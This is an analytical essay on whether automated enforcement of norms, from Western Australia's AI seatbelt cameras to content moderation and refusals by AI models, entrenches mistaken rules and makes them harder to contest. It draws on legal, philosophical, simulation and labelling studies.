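# Does automated enforcement of prevailing norms entrench error and make it harder to contest?

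## Norms, automated enforcement and two kinds of error

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect and punish breaches of a rule, or to make them impossible, with little or no human decision in each case. Road authorities use it against speeding and phone use, online platforms use it to block posts and users, and AI assistants do something similar when they decline a request. Critics say automated enforcement makes mistaken rules and wrong decisions harder to correct. Others think the danger is small because rules differ between operators and operators can change their software. The example of seatbelt cameras in Western Australia illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss this disagreement.

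The cameras photograph the front seats of passing cars. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, AI software screens every image and deletes those with no suspected offence, and at least two human adjudicators review the rest before a fine goes out. Fines began on 8 October 2025, after a warning period. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports more than 53,000 fines in six months for seatbelts alone.

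Kirk's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers, children committing* describes one of these fines, which went to a Perth mother it calls Lisa. She had fastened her daughter's seatbelt before they set out, but during the drive the girl, who is neurodivergent, slipped it under her arm without Lisa noticing. Lisa was fined A$550 and given eight demerit points, two-thirds of her allowance. She said she could hardly have braked or swerved across the lanes of a busy freeway to fix the belt.

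Lisa does not dispute what the photograph showed. She objects to the law, which holds a driver responsible for a passenger's belt and does not distinguish between a parent who never buckled the child in and one whose child moved the belt later. That law is not new. In *WA AI cameras*, Page quotes the state's Road Safety Commissioner, Adrian Warner: "Nobody's changed any laws, (but now) we're enforcing at scale."

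### What a norm is, and which norms prevail

A norm here is a rule of conduct backed by sanctions, whether it is a law, a platform's or an employer's rule, or an unwritten social expectation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a sanction broadly, as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, so a raised eyebrow counts as well as a fine. The paper also separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which nobody can state precisely although everyone recognises a breach. Its example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. The seatbelt law is explicit, so an adjudicator can check a photograph against it, but much of what a chatbot has to judge is governed by implicit norms.

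A norm can be "prevailing" because most people hold it or because the people with the power to punish support it, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Wearing a seatbelt prevails in both senses, or nearly so. Even Ross Taylor, who coordinates a group campaigning against the cameras, put compliance in Western Australia at 98 per cent in 6PR's *'Robodebt on wheels'* (2026). It is less clear that the rule penalising drivers for passengers who don't wear seatbelts prevails in both senses.

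New South Wales, which runs similar cameras, provides some evidence. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) summarises a study by the NRMA, an insurer and roadside-assistance provider. Seatbelt fines in the state rose by 2,357 per cent in a year, to 132,755 in 2024–25, and cameras accounted for 126,728 of them. Of the camera fines, 88 per cent were for wearing a belt wrongly and only 12 per cent for wearing none. In an NRMA survey, a third of respondents said they would still drive if a passenger over 16 had the belt on wrongly, and 40 per cent mistakenly believed that the passenger would be fined as well as the driver. These findings suggest that the state is enforcing, in very large numbers, a rule that many of the people under it either misunderstand or would not follow. The survey does not establish that drivers find the rule unjust, because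 people can misunderstand a law without rejecting it. The NRMA wants the law changed so that a driver can nominate an adult passenger to take the fine.

People's conduct ordinarily departs somewhat from the rules. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, observes that law partly records how people behave and partly sets a target for how they should, and that speeding and jaywalking are everyday examples of the gap. He adds that too wide a gap is itself harmful, because people stop taking the rules seriously. Preventing that harm is one respectable reason to automate enforcement, and safety is another. Reece Whitby, the Western Australian minister responsible, told reporters that seatbelt offences had fallen by 75 per cent towards the end of 2025 and that unworn or badly worn belts figure in about a fifth of road deaths. The 75 per cent is the minister's own figure, and nothing in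 Page's account rules out other causes for the fall, but an assessor should not begin by assuming that automated enforcement has no benefits.

### Three ways to automate enforcement

With the Western Australian cameras, people can still commit the forbidden act, but software detects it and a penalty follows. Custers writes that in many countries the whole process for speeding, from the camera's signal to the printed fine, is now automatic or nearly so. Detection without automatic penalties tends not to last. He reports that police often switch off number-plate recognition systems because they cannot follow up all the alerts, which puts pressure on operators to automate the penalty too.

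Camera enforcement removes the officer at the roadside, who could give a warning, listen to an excuse or let an offence pass. Another driver in Kirk's report, Tom, received seven fines for the same offence after cameras recorded him several times in one day. He said that if a policeman had stopped him the first time, he would have paid the fine and changed the habit. Western Australia has restored some of this discretion, but only after the penalty has been issued. The driver has to request a review, which is free, and the state can waive fines that accumulated before the first notice arrived. Drivers can also still break the rule openly and defend the breach in court.

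Enforcement by design takes that away, because the builder of the system leaves no way to commit the breach. Legal writers call this technoregulation. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, calls it regimentation, an older term from research on interacting software agents, and reserves "enforcement" for detecting and sanctioning. With geofencing, for example, a drone's software will not fly it into the zone around an airport. Custers gives the example of a customer who dislikes a clause in a contract. The customer can strike the clause out of a paper contract, sign it and send it back, but a web page with a single checkbox allows no such reply. Enforcement by design leaves no officer to argue with and no breach for a court to consider. The rule need not even be a law, since a manufacturer can build in its own preferences, sometimes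 without meaning to. Custers grants that people can hack software, but the average citizen cannot, and it is usually illegal.

Blocking can also go wrong. Ghoroghi proposes placing a checking program, a running simulation of a building, between the AI systems that control the building and its equipment, so that commands that break the rules do not execute. The simulation is a model whose sensors drift and whose calibration slips, so Ghoroghi treats recourse for people affected by wrongful blocks as one of the scheme's open problems. Unlike a wrong fine, which arrives in the post, a wrong block may leave nothing that anyone could appeal against.

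In the newest arrangement, a general AI assistant acts as the enforcer. A developer builds the model, and a deployer puts it to use and chooses the rules it enforces. If a user asks for something those rules forbid, the assistant may refuse, warn the user, or report the request to somebody. Leibo and colleagues compare refusal to the moderation of an online forum, except that the chatbot moderates its own content. Refusal resembles enforcement by design but is weaker, because the user can often do the thing without the assistant's help. A warning leaves the choice with the user. When the assistant reports a request, it detects the violation but leaves any sanction to whoever receives the report.

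The assistant more often replaces a helper, such as a clerk or a colleague, than a policeman. That person could have asked what the request was for and made an exception. Because many of the norms are implicit, a user whose request is refused may also be unable to identify a rule and argue that it does not apply.

### Wrong decisions and wrong rules

An error of application is a decision that is wrong by the norm's own terms, such as a fine for someone who did not break the rule. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) describes speed cameras in England that failed to register rapid changes in the limits shown on variable signs, and so activated wrongly 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025. The speed limits themselves were not in question. The fault affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of activations, which helps explain why it went unnoticed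 for years. Tracy Westall, who led the independent review, wrote that it might have stayed hidden without dashcam footage from a member of the public.

Australian lawyers allege similar mistakes in circumstances closer to the opening case. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, Avinash Singh of the firm Astor Legal says that cameras have mistaken wallets and glasses cases for phones. Singh has an interest in clients who want to fight their fines, and he gives examples but no error rate.

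An error in the norm is different, because applying a mistaken or unjust norm correctly still does wrong. Sanctions do not guarantee that a norm is sound. Leibo and colleagues think that shared standards of conduct mostly help people to live together, but acknowledge that they can also stabilise bad behaviour. If Lisa is right about the law, her fine is an example of this kind of error, and better cameras would make matters worse, because software that detected a belt under an arm more reliably would lead to more parents in her position being fined.

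So a system can make few errors of one kind and many of the other. The minister defends the cameras by saying that "the vast majority of fines are accurate". That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether a driver should pay for what a passenger did. In England, few would quarrel with the rule, but the machine sometimes applied it wrongly. The number of withdrawn fines is not a clean measure of either kind of error. In Western Australia, reviewers changed about 60 per cent of the decisions they reviewed (the overturn rate), but Smy quotes the minister as saying that the state waived a number of fines because they had come in quick succession, to drivers who did not yet know about the cameras. Those fines could have been waived even if both the picture and the rule were right.

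A person can likewise contest either a finding that they broke a rule or the rule itself. Lisa can have her fine reviewed for free, but a review determines whether the offence took place, and it did. The state's answer to drivers like her is that "the law is clear". She objects to the rule, which is a matter for another body on another timetable. Ghoroghi borrows a relevant distinction from the economists Buchanan and Tullock, between choosing rules and making choices within them. Western Australia is reviewing its penalties and may offer probation in place of a fine for a first offence. But Warner was firm that the penalty review does not cover the cameras, that changing a driver's liability for passengers would take longer, and that most of the changes would probably come in 2027 or later. In the meantime, four more fixed cameras were to start issuing fines on 1 December 2026.

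*Contestability* covers both levels. It means the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. A right of appeal is of little practical use against evidence that officials have instructions to believe. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest, as a matter for further study, that machine outputs acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, regardless of what the machine understands. The English cameras had such a rule behind them, a "type approval" that made their data easier to admit in court as evidence of fact. The Home Office has now revoked it.

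### The dispute

Some people fear that automated enforcement entrenches error, making it more persistent or harder to correct than it would otherwise be. They are worried about entrenchment that nobody chose, unlike when legislators deliberately protect a rule from casual amendment. They argue that a faulty program repeats the same mistake wherever it runs, while a faulty officer makes mistakes one at a time. If many deployers rely on the same or similar models (known as monoculture), they will all make the same mistake together. As for bad norms, Custers argues that societies discover them partly through people who break them, so perfect enforcement would cut off that evidence. Those who fear entrenchment also argue that people lose anyone to argue with, which makes both kinds of error harder to challenge. The extreme case is lock-in, where contrary evidence can no longer dislodge the norm.

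The other side has three replies. The first is that many deployers use different rules, so no single error governs everyone. Leibo and colleagues stress how far standards properly vary, so that what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a search engine. The second is that deployers control the rule and can soften the penalty, add a warning period or switch the software off. Western Australia, for example, gave drivers months of cautions before the fines began. The third is that correcting a program is easier than retraining a police force, and one correction reaches every place where the program runs. But the software is only part of what has to be reversed. WhichCar reports that cameras in Canberra issued seatbelt fines for months before officials noticed that the law had never authorised the cameras to detect that offence. The authorities soon corrected the legal basis, but about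 6,500 drivers had already paid, and the agency regards their cases, including the demerit points, as "settled".

### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a particular system should first ask whether the norm could be wrong and how anyone would find out. If the norm is beyond serious doubt, half of the entrenchment argument no longer applies and the rest concerns accuracy. The next step is to check how well the norm that the machine applies, which may be cruder, matches the one people hold. The assessor can count errors only after settling what the right answer is, and should compare the result with human enforcers rather than with perfection. The last step is to ask whether the errors lead to more errors over time.

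The remaining questions about correction are whether a person can contest a decision in practice and, separately, whether anyone can contest the rule. Pluralism and reversibility come last because they are claims about escaping or repairing error, and how much they matter depends on how much error there is and whether anyone is in a position to notice it.

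## Whether the norm could be wrong, and how anyone would find out

Lisa, the Perth mother fined A$550, thinks the seatbelt law itself is mistaken. She may or may not be right. A legislature can have good reasons for making drivers answer for their passengers, since a looser rule invites excuses, but it can also misjudge how hard the rule will be on parents. Somebody has to be able to notice if the rule is bad. Custers argues that people who break rules help expose the bad ones, an idea with a much longer history.

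People rarely notice by introspection that one of their norms is wrong. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that hardly any two ages or countries have settled on the same rules of conduct, yet the people of each regard their own as self-evident. He blamed custom, which is strongest on subjects where nobody expects to have to give reasons. He also thought that where one class dominates, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests. Public opinion can enforce such rules without the law, and though its penalties are milder than a court's, Mill wrote that it "leaves fewer means of escape".

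His remedy was to let people try other ways of living, which he called "experiments of living", and to judge the results in practice. He accepted the need for enforcement, since he thought that nearly everything valuable in life depends on restraining what other people do. But he held that society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. This principle would allow a law requiring drivers to buckle in children, but would count against one requiring adults to buckle themselves in, since an unbelted adult mostly endangers himself.

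### Laws that changed after people broke them

Moxie Marlinspike, who worked on privacy software, applied a similar thought to policing in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), written just after the exposure of PRISM, an American surveillance programme. Minnesota had legalised same-sex marriage that year, although its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised cannabis, which residents had previously smoked illegally. Marlinspike asked readers to imagine that police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s. He argued that nobody would then have tried cannabis or known a same-sex couple, and that either reform would have been unlikely.

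Free speech lets people discuss other ways of living, but Moxie thinks that people can only want what they know, and that experience changes their desires in a way that discussion does not.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted the passage with approval in *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013). He made a similar argument in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), writing that the ability to smoke cannabis in private was essential to its eventual legalisation. Nobody knows yet which illegal acts will lead to reform, so a society cannot simply protect the useful ones. He added that surveillance encourages societies to make more things illegal.

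Nobody can rerun the history of Minnesota with perfect policing, so the claim rests on plausibility. It is quite plausible for same-sex relationships, because a couple who live together show their relatives and neighbours what such a life is like, and perfect enforcement would have prevented that. The claim is weaker for cannabis because, as one of Schneier's readers objected, people could have tried the drug somewhere else.

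Schneier emphasises the privacy that new ideas need to develop, whereas Moxie's example requires that people have seen same-sex relationships or taken part in them. If a breach stays entirely secret, only the people who commit it learn from it. For others to learn that a norm is wrong, people must be able to break it safely enough to carry on and openly enough to be noticed.

The argument applies only to norms that forbid too much. Under another of Schneier's posts, *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016), a reader pointed out that slavery, abuse in marriage and child labour were once legal and were less likely to be criticised because of it. Lawbreaking did little to expose child labour, because employers who used it broke no law. Reformers needed a new law banning it, and then someone to enforce that law against employers who preferred the old arrangement.

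### Variation and selection

Custers turns the idea into a theory of how legal systems develop. He expects perfect enforcement to leave people fewer ways to challenge a rule, courts less discretion, and officials less room to respond proportionately.

Custers illustrates challenges to norms with apartheid in South Africa, where both the rules and the procedures for changing them were unjust. People who suffer under such rules often have to resort to civil disobedience before anyone will negotiate with them. Technology makes rules harder to challenge, partly because it can be unclear who set them. Online platforms decide for themselves what counts as hate speech or fake news, then filter it without any parliamentary debate. Custers accepts that legislators could change this.

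Automated enforcement brings fewer disputes before the courts, so they lose influence and the chance to refine a rule or strike it down. A speed camera triggers a fine regardless of the circumstances, while a judge can cancel it after hearing that the driver's wife was in labour.

Proportionate enforcement has depended on a shortage of staff. Police and prosecutors have always had to choose which offences to pursue, and this has spared people punishment for trivial breaches. Once software detects every breach at little cost, the shortage disappears and officials find it harder to ignore what has been flagged. Custers gives the example of jaywalking in the middle of the night with nobody in sight, when the rule serves no purpose.

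Custers then compares law with biological evolution. In a species, mutation produces variation, and natural selection favours the variants that suit the environment. In a legal system, disobedience, patchy enforcement and judicial discretion produce the variation, and lawmakers and courts choose among the departures from the rules. Species with more genetic variation survive better, and he expects the same of legal systems. Without variation, the rules would stay the same while people's ideas of fairness changed.

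His historical example is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of those countries, including Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, have since repealed them.

The analogy between rule-breaking and mutation works only if something selects the good deviations. Longer legs help an antelope escape predators, but no such impartial test applies to departures from the law. Custers leaves the choice to officers, lawmakers and judges. He says the rules that survive may be those that best fit people's values, which does not make them just, and in a prejudiced society an unjust norm fits very well. He admits that evolution need not mean improvement and that deviations from rules, like mutations, are usually not a good thing. Most drivers whom the cameras catch breaking the seatbelt law are probably not proposing an alternative to it. They forgot,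 could not be bothered, or did not notice what a child was doing in the back. Counting breaches will not identify the rare one that exposes a fault in the rule, so somebody has to pick it out.

The blasphemy example is also weak evidence that a lapse in enforcement leads to repeal. Prosecutors presumably lost interest in the offence because public opinion had changed, and the same change could explain the repeals. The example does show that a rule can go unenforced for decades before anyone repeals it. Had software been issuing blasphemy fines all that time, people would have kept paying for an offence that hardly anyone cared about until somebody switched the software off or changed the law.

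Custers wants to protect the freedom of officers and judges not to enforce the law. Despite his paper's title, he does not think citizens have a right to break it. He calls such a right an oxymoron, because rules are pointless if people can decide for themselves which to follow. An officer who let an offence pass would have to explain why, and software could record these decisions to keep officers consistent with one another. Custers also thinks society should decide which rules require unconditional compliance and which should escape perfect enforcement. A camera system could meet much of what he asks for if a person with the discretion to let an offence pass reviewed each case before the fine went out. Adjudicators who only check whether a photograph shows an offence would not be enough.

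### Norms that people enforce without believing in them

The argument so far assumes that people who dislike a norm will show it when they safely can. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide their dislike, a practice he calls preference falsification. He held that much of the support for the Soviet regime was illusory, as Centola, Willer and Macy recount in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). People pretended to be enthusiastic because they feared being denounced by neighbours who were pretending for the same reason. Surveys have found milder cases. White Americans in the late 1960s grossly overestimated other whites' support for segregation, and students in one study of campus drinking were less comfortable with alcohol than they believed other students were.

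Fear of punishment explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but not why they would also punish others for breaking it. Centola and colleagues hypothesized that people who comply without believing in the norm worry about looking like fakes, and that punishing someone else is an easy way to look sincere. They built a computer simulation to test whether this motive could spread an unpopular norm through a population.

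The simulation has 1,000 agents on a grid, most often with eight neighbours each. A few are true believers, who always follow the norm. The rest are disbelievers, who privately oppose it with a strength of conviction *S* that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start everyone acts on their private view and nobody puts pressure on anybody. The agents then take turns in random order. Let *P* be the share of an agent's neighbours who are pressing for compliance, minus the share who are pressing for defiance. A disbeliever

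- complies with the norm if *P* > *S*, and
- also presses others to comply if *P* > *S* + *K*,

where *K* is the cost of enforcing, fixed at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. Agents who are acting on their real beliefs follow a different rule. They press their neighbours only if *S* × *W* > *K*, where *W* is the share of neighbours behaving contrary to the agent's wishes. True believers have an *S* of 1, so they start pressing when more than one neighbour in eight defies the norm, and they stop when nearly everyone complies.

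Suppose three believers stand next to one another. Most of their neighbours defy the norm, so the believers start pressing them to comply. A disbeliever who borders all three faces a pressure of three-eighths, or 0.375. Some disbelievers push back at first, but that is enough pressure to make almost any disbeliever comply. Those with an *S* below 0.25, about two-thirds of disbelievers, will also start pressing others. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on agents further out, so enforcement spreads across the grid, even to agents with no believer near them. The believers can then stop enforcing the norm, because disbelievers are enforcing it.

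Five believers clustered together could set off this process among 995 disbelievers, even when the modellers added five equally stubborn opponents. The process did not start when the five believers were scattered at random. When every agent could observe all the others, it did not start unless believers made up about a third of the population. It also failed when the modellers replaced more than about a tenth of the local ties with ties to random agents. Centola and colleagues explain all these failures the same way: disbelievers who see a fair sample of the population can tell how little support the norm has.

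In a further experiment, disbelievers could gradually come to believe in the norm they had been enforcing. Enforcement then collapsed, because the converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity and stopped pressuring the others.

The modellers call their work a thought experiment about one kind of peer pressure, and they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured their mechanism over the alternatives. They also cite a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives in which close local ties made people's view of the norm more accurate, because friends admitted their lapses to each other. Still, the model shows that an unpopular norm can spread in this way without enforcement from above, a point Macy also makes in a short summary of the work. Visible support for a norm, even zealous support, is therefore poor evidence that people accept it. A deployer who automates the rule that the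 public seems keenest to enforce could be automating one that most people would like to be rid of.

The model's designers did not explore easy and certain enforcement, but some of its consequences follow from their rules. If enforcing placed no burden on anyone, *K* would fall to zero. With two neighbours in eight pressing for compliance, the share of disbelievers willing to join in would rise from a third to two-thirds. But opponents could also push back without any burden, and might stop the process before it started. Automated enforcement does not help both sides equally, because the people who run the cameras choose which rule to enforce.

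A more realistic model adds a constant pressure *A*, which the machine exerts on every agent, so that a disbeliever complies if *P* + *A* > *S*. If *A* is large enough, everyone complies, even if they all know that nobody supports the norm. Certain enforcement also prevents the discovery that ends Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, from which the paper takes its title. If people obey only because they wrongly expect punishment, a child who laughs at the emperor and suffers nothing shows them their mistake. If enforcement is certain, the child is fined, which confirms that they were right to expect punishment.

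In other ways, automated enforcement misleads people less than pressure from neighbours does. A camera records only conduct, so a driver gains nothing by pretending to admire the seatbelt law. Everyone knows why he is wearing the belt, so nobody mistakes his compliance for approval. In the model, if the authorities switched the cameras off before anyone had begun pressuring others to comply, people who don't believe in the norm would go back to defying it.

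The danger is greater when automated enforcement also restricts what people say. A platform that removes posts criticising a norm gives its users a skewed sample of opinion, and in the simulation unpopular norms spread only among agents with a skewed sample. Removing those posts would also silence the first few people to speak up, who in Kuran's account can set off a norm's sudden collapse. An assessor should check whether a system that enforces a rule about conduct also restricts criticism of that rule.

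### The case for strict enforcement

In his first inaugural address, in 1869, which Salem Press reprints, President Ulysses Grant promised to execute every law whether or not he approved of it, and said he knew of no more effective way to get "bad or obnoxious laws" repealed than "their stringent execution". He did not explain why, but his reasoning was presumably that a bad law annoys few people, and hardly anyone with influence, when officials seldom apply it. If they apply it to everybody, people will demand a change.

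A reader of Schneier's 2013 post made the same point about American speed limits. Drivers tolerate limits that he considers ludicrously low because they can usually ignore them, and he argued that ticketing every breach would create much more pressure for sensible ones. On this view, lax enforcement entrenches bad norms. The blasphemy laws fit Grant's theory at least as well as they fit Custers's, since a law that troubled nobody gave legislators little reason to act quickly.

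Steven Foster, a lawyer, sets out a fuller version of this argument, which he rejects, in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*. In this version, perfect enforcement would show that many laws are too broad, out of date or badly adapted to people's needs. Public frustration would push legislators to cut them back, and the remaining laws would apply to everyone in the same way. Foster objects mainly that constant monitoring would weaken people's judgement and invite tyranny, and that no written code can capture every nuance of right and wrong. These objections are serious, but they largely don't address whether frustration would lead to repeal, and neither Foster nor Grant offers any data on that.

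Whether strict enforcement creates pressure to change a bad law depends largely on who suffers from it. Speed limits affect nearly everyone who drives, including legislators and their friends. Sodomy laws affected a minority, and strict enforcement would have imprisoned many of the people with the most reason to oppose them without affecting the majority. Mill warned that in a democracy the people who exercise power are not always those subject to it.

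People also have to be angry at the rule rather than at its enforcement. Custers reports that opponents of speed cameras in Iowa argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. They wanted to ban the cameras but did not object to the speed limit. Western Australia also has a campaign against its cameras. In New South Wales, however, the NRMA wants to change the rule itself, and it proposed the change alongside its study of the surge in fines. This is roughly what Grant would have predicted, although the law has not changed yet.

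Another objection to lax enforcement is that it lets officials pick their targets. Moxie quotes estimates that American federal criminal law fills about 27,000 pages and incorporates nearly 10,000 regulations, so almost everyone has broken some part of it. An officer who dislikes someone can then usually find an offence. Another of Schneier's readers described police who break up drinking parties, sending the "good kids" home to their parents but ticketing the "bad kids". A camera that fines every offending driver treats both groups alike. This is a strong argument against Custers's proposal, because an officer with the discretion to spare a harassed parent can also spare his friends. Requiring officers to explain their decisions would help if someone read the explanations.

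Moxie fears that more monitoring would make punishment purely selective, because those in power would have a recorded offence to use against anyone they wished to punish. The worst arrangement combines complete detection with discretionary punishment. Officials would have little opportunity for favouritism if they had to punish everything they detected, and they would have less to use against people if they detected little. Anyone assessing a particular system therefore needs to know what happens to the offences that software records but nobody punishes, and who can search them.

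The simplest objection to the whole argument is that many norms are sound and people benefit when others obey them. People can debate drink-driving laws without anyone driving drunk. Mill's limit again helps distinguish the cases. People in same-sex relationships and most cannabis smokers bear most of the risk of their own choices, while drunk drivers endanger everyone else on the road. When a norm prevents serious harm to others and anyone can examine the reasons for it, an occasional breach provides little new evidence and risks serious harm.

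### Compliance without judgement

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) accepts that reply for some cases. He grants that it would be hard to object to the purpose of a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit, or one that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine. But he has doubts about the ideal behind such devices, in which a norm determines exactly what each person must do in each situation and technology prevents them from doing anything else.

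He illustrates what exactness could mean with the "micro-directive", a term from the legal scholars Casey and Niblett. Software would calculate a speed limit for each driver instead of applying one limit to the whole road. The limit might be 51.2 miles per hour for someone with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. If the car then slowed down on its own, the driver would neither interpret the rule nor decide to follow it.

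Günther warns that under such a regime only the state would know what it had required of everyone else, so citizens could no longer imagine themselves in one another's position and solidarity among them would break down. This could also make bad norms harder to detect. Lisa could tell other parents what had happened to her, and they could see that the same rule applied to them. A driver with an unreasonably low personal limit might have nobody to compare it with and never learn that it was unreasonable.

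Günther also fears that people who never have to apply a norm or motivate themselves to obey it would lose their capacity for moral judgement, and with it their ability to criticise the norms. He worries that people will stop forming objections, whereas Custers worries that objections will not reach the lawmaker. Günther gives no evidence that this has happened, and a speed limiter alone seems unlikely to cause it, since a driver who cannot speed still has plenty of moral decisions to make. He treats the matter as one of degree, so the concern grows as such devices cover more of life.

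### What the historical cases favour

Same-sex marriage in Minnesota is the best case for those who fear perfect enforcement. The old law burdened a minority, the conduct harmed nobody else, and people learned about it largely by living it or knowing someone who did. Good evidence for Grant's view would be a law that officials enforced strictly against politically influential people and that legislators soon repealed because of the outcry. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 partly fits. Federal officers who seized people in Northern cities turned many Northerners against it. But Congress did not repeal it until 1864, during the Civil War, so it is weak evidence that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed.

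Segregation in the American South is a hard case for both Grant's argument and Moxie's. One of Schneier's readers remarked that the Jim Crow laws were very well enforced, and that few Black Americans dared to break them until the civil rights movement organised mass violations. Decades of strict enforcement had not brought repeal, which counts against Grant. The protesters then broke the law in public and expected arrest, whereas Moxie's argument might suggest that they would rely on escaping detection. Cameras and automatic fines would have made such a protest more expensive, but enforcement by design, such as a locked gate that kept protesters from reaching the seats, could have made it impossible.

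### Finding out without a breach

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask how a society that is collectively in error could find its moral blind spots and keep them out of the AI systems it builds. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks that certain institutions and social practices reduce the risk of systematic moral error. He calls the study of these institutions and practices social moral epistemology.

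An anonymous survey that asks people whether they accept a rule is one way to reveal disagreement that their conduct conceals. Centola and colleagues cite a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people went along with a group's judgement although they knew it to be false, but stopped once they were sure of anonymity. The NRMA's survey of drivers revealed such disagreement to a limited extent.

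Automated enforcement can also produce evidence about whether a norm is wrong. For example, occasional roadside checks in New South Wales might well have missed how many seat belt offences involve belts worn incorrectly. The records from automated enforcement help only if the operator publishes them and someone has a formal way to change the rule. Enforcement by design, which makes breaches impossible, leaves no record of them, but the builder could have the system log attempts and ask people why they made them.

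## Whether the machine applies the norm that people hold

A school can automate enforcement of its dress code in several ways. It can pay people to label photographs of outfits and train a model to imitate their judgments. It can write out the dress code and give it to a language model as an instruction. Or it can ask a language model whether an outfit is suitable and rely on what the model learned in its general training. Each method can produce a norm that differs from the one the teachers hold.

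When a model is trained on labelled photographs, the labellers and whoever wrote their instructions decide what counts as a short skirt. The labellers see only the outfit, so they cannot know that a pupil has outgrown her uniform and is waiting for a new one. Disagreement among them also tends to be lost. If fourteen out of twenty see a violation and the majority decides, the photograph is labelled a violation, and the training data does not show that six saw none.

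When a machine enforces a written policy, whoever writes the policy, normally the deployer, decides which norm the machine applies. The writer can include only the exceptions they think of in advance. Teachers who would have ignored a costume on the day of the school play may never think to write that exception into the dress code.

In general training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text, and its developer then adjusts it, often by having people rate its answers. The resulting standard comes from the writers, the raters and the developer, none of whom had this school in mind. People who wrote little of the text have little influence on the standard. A written policy depends on general training too, because the model interprets the policy's words using meanings it has already learned. A school policy that forbids "inappropriate" clothing therefore leaves most of the decision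 to the developer.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Labels can misrepresent a norm even when the labellers are careful. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school-meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw photographs or, for the forum, short comments.

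One group never saw the rule and only reported whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged every item.

People who judged only the features found more violations, even though the rules consisted of nothing but those features and the two procedures should have given the same result. The difference averaged between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was greatest on borderline items. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 38 per cent of all the photographs, and on 63 per cent of those where labellers disagreed substantially about the features.

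The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the judgement was about, for example clothes for an office or school, but withheld the rule. A better idea of the context therefore does not seem to explain the gap. They suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken finding of guilt could harm someone, while a mistake about a skirt's length only misdescribes a skirt. They did not test this explanation directly.

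Models trained on the feature labels were harsher too, wrongly reporting violations more often than models trained on direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. They lost as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 per cent of their training labels had been noise. For forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 per cent.

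Nobody in the experiment faced a real penalty, and the participants all came from one marketplace. The difference was also small for forum comments, which are the closest of the four to what platforms moderate. The lenient verdict may not be the right one either. A school that worries about sugar might want its rule applied to the letter, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether good judgement starts from the facts or from the verdict. But a school that reuses ready-made feature labels gets a stricter rule than its teachers would apply, even though nobody chose to make it stricter.

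Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely do this, but too few developers disclose their methods for the researchers to prove it. They advise anyone buying such a system to test it against human judgements of whether the actual rule was broken, collected for the setting where the system will be used.

### What language models bring with them

A deployer who uses a language model may not need labels, but can still split a judgement into factual questions. *xList-Hate* (2026), for example, proposes detecting hate speech with a checklist. A checklist makes a decision easier to explain, but it resembles the procedure that produced the harsher verdicts. The labellers in that experiment were people, so it would take a separate test to find out whether language models also answer the two kinds of question differently.

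*xList-Hate* also notes that language models often disagree with one another about the same content. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured this disagreement in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built sentences by combining the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral ones brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

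Seven systems then scored the sentences from 0 to 1. Four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and one was Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what standard the models had already learned.

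The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences attacking "woke people" averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 on Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

These differences do not always lead to different decisions, because the systems have different cut-offs. Judging from the results, OpenAI's service flags sentences that score above about 0.40, and Mistral's flags those above 0.629. The positive sentences are better evidence of a real conflict. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 and 0.03, so a platform using Mistral's service would have flagged them and one using OpenAI's would have let them through.

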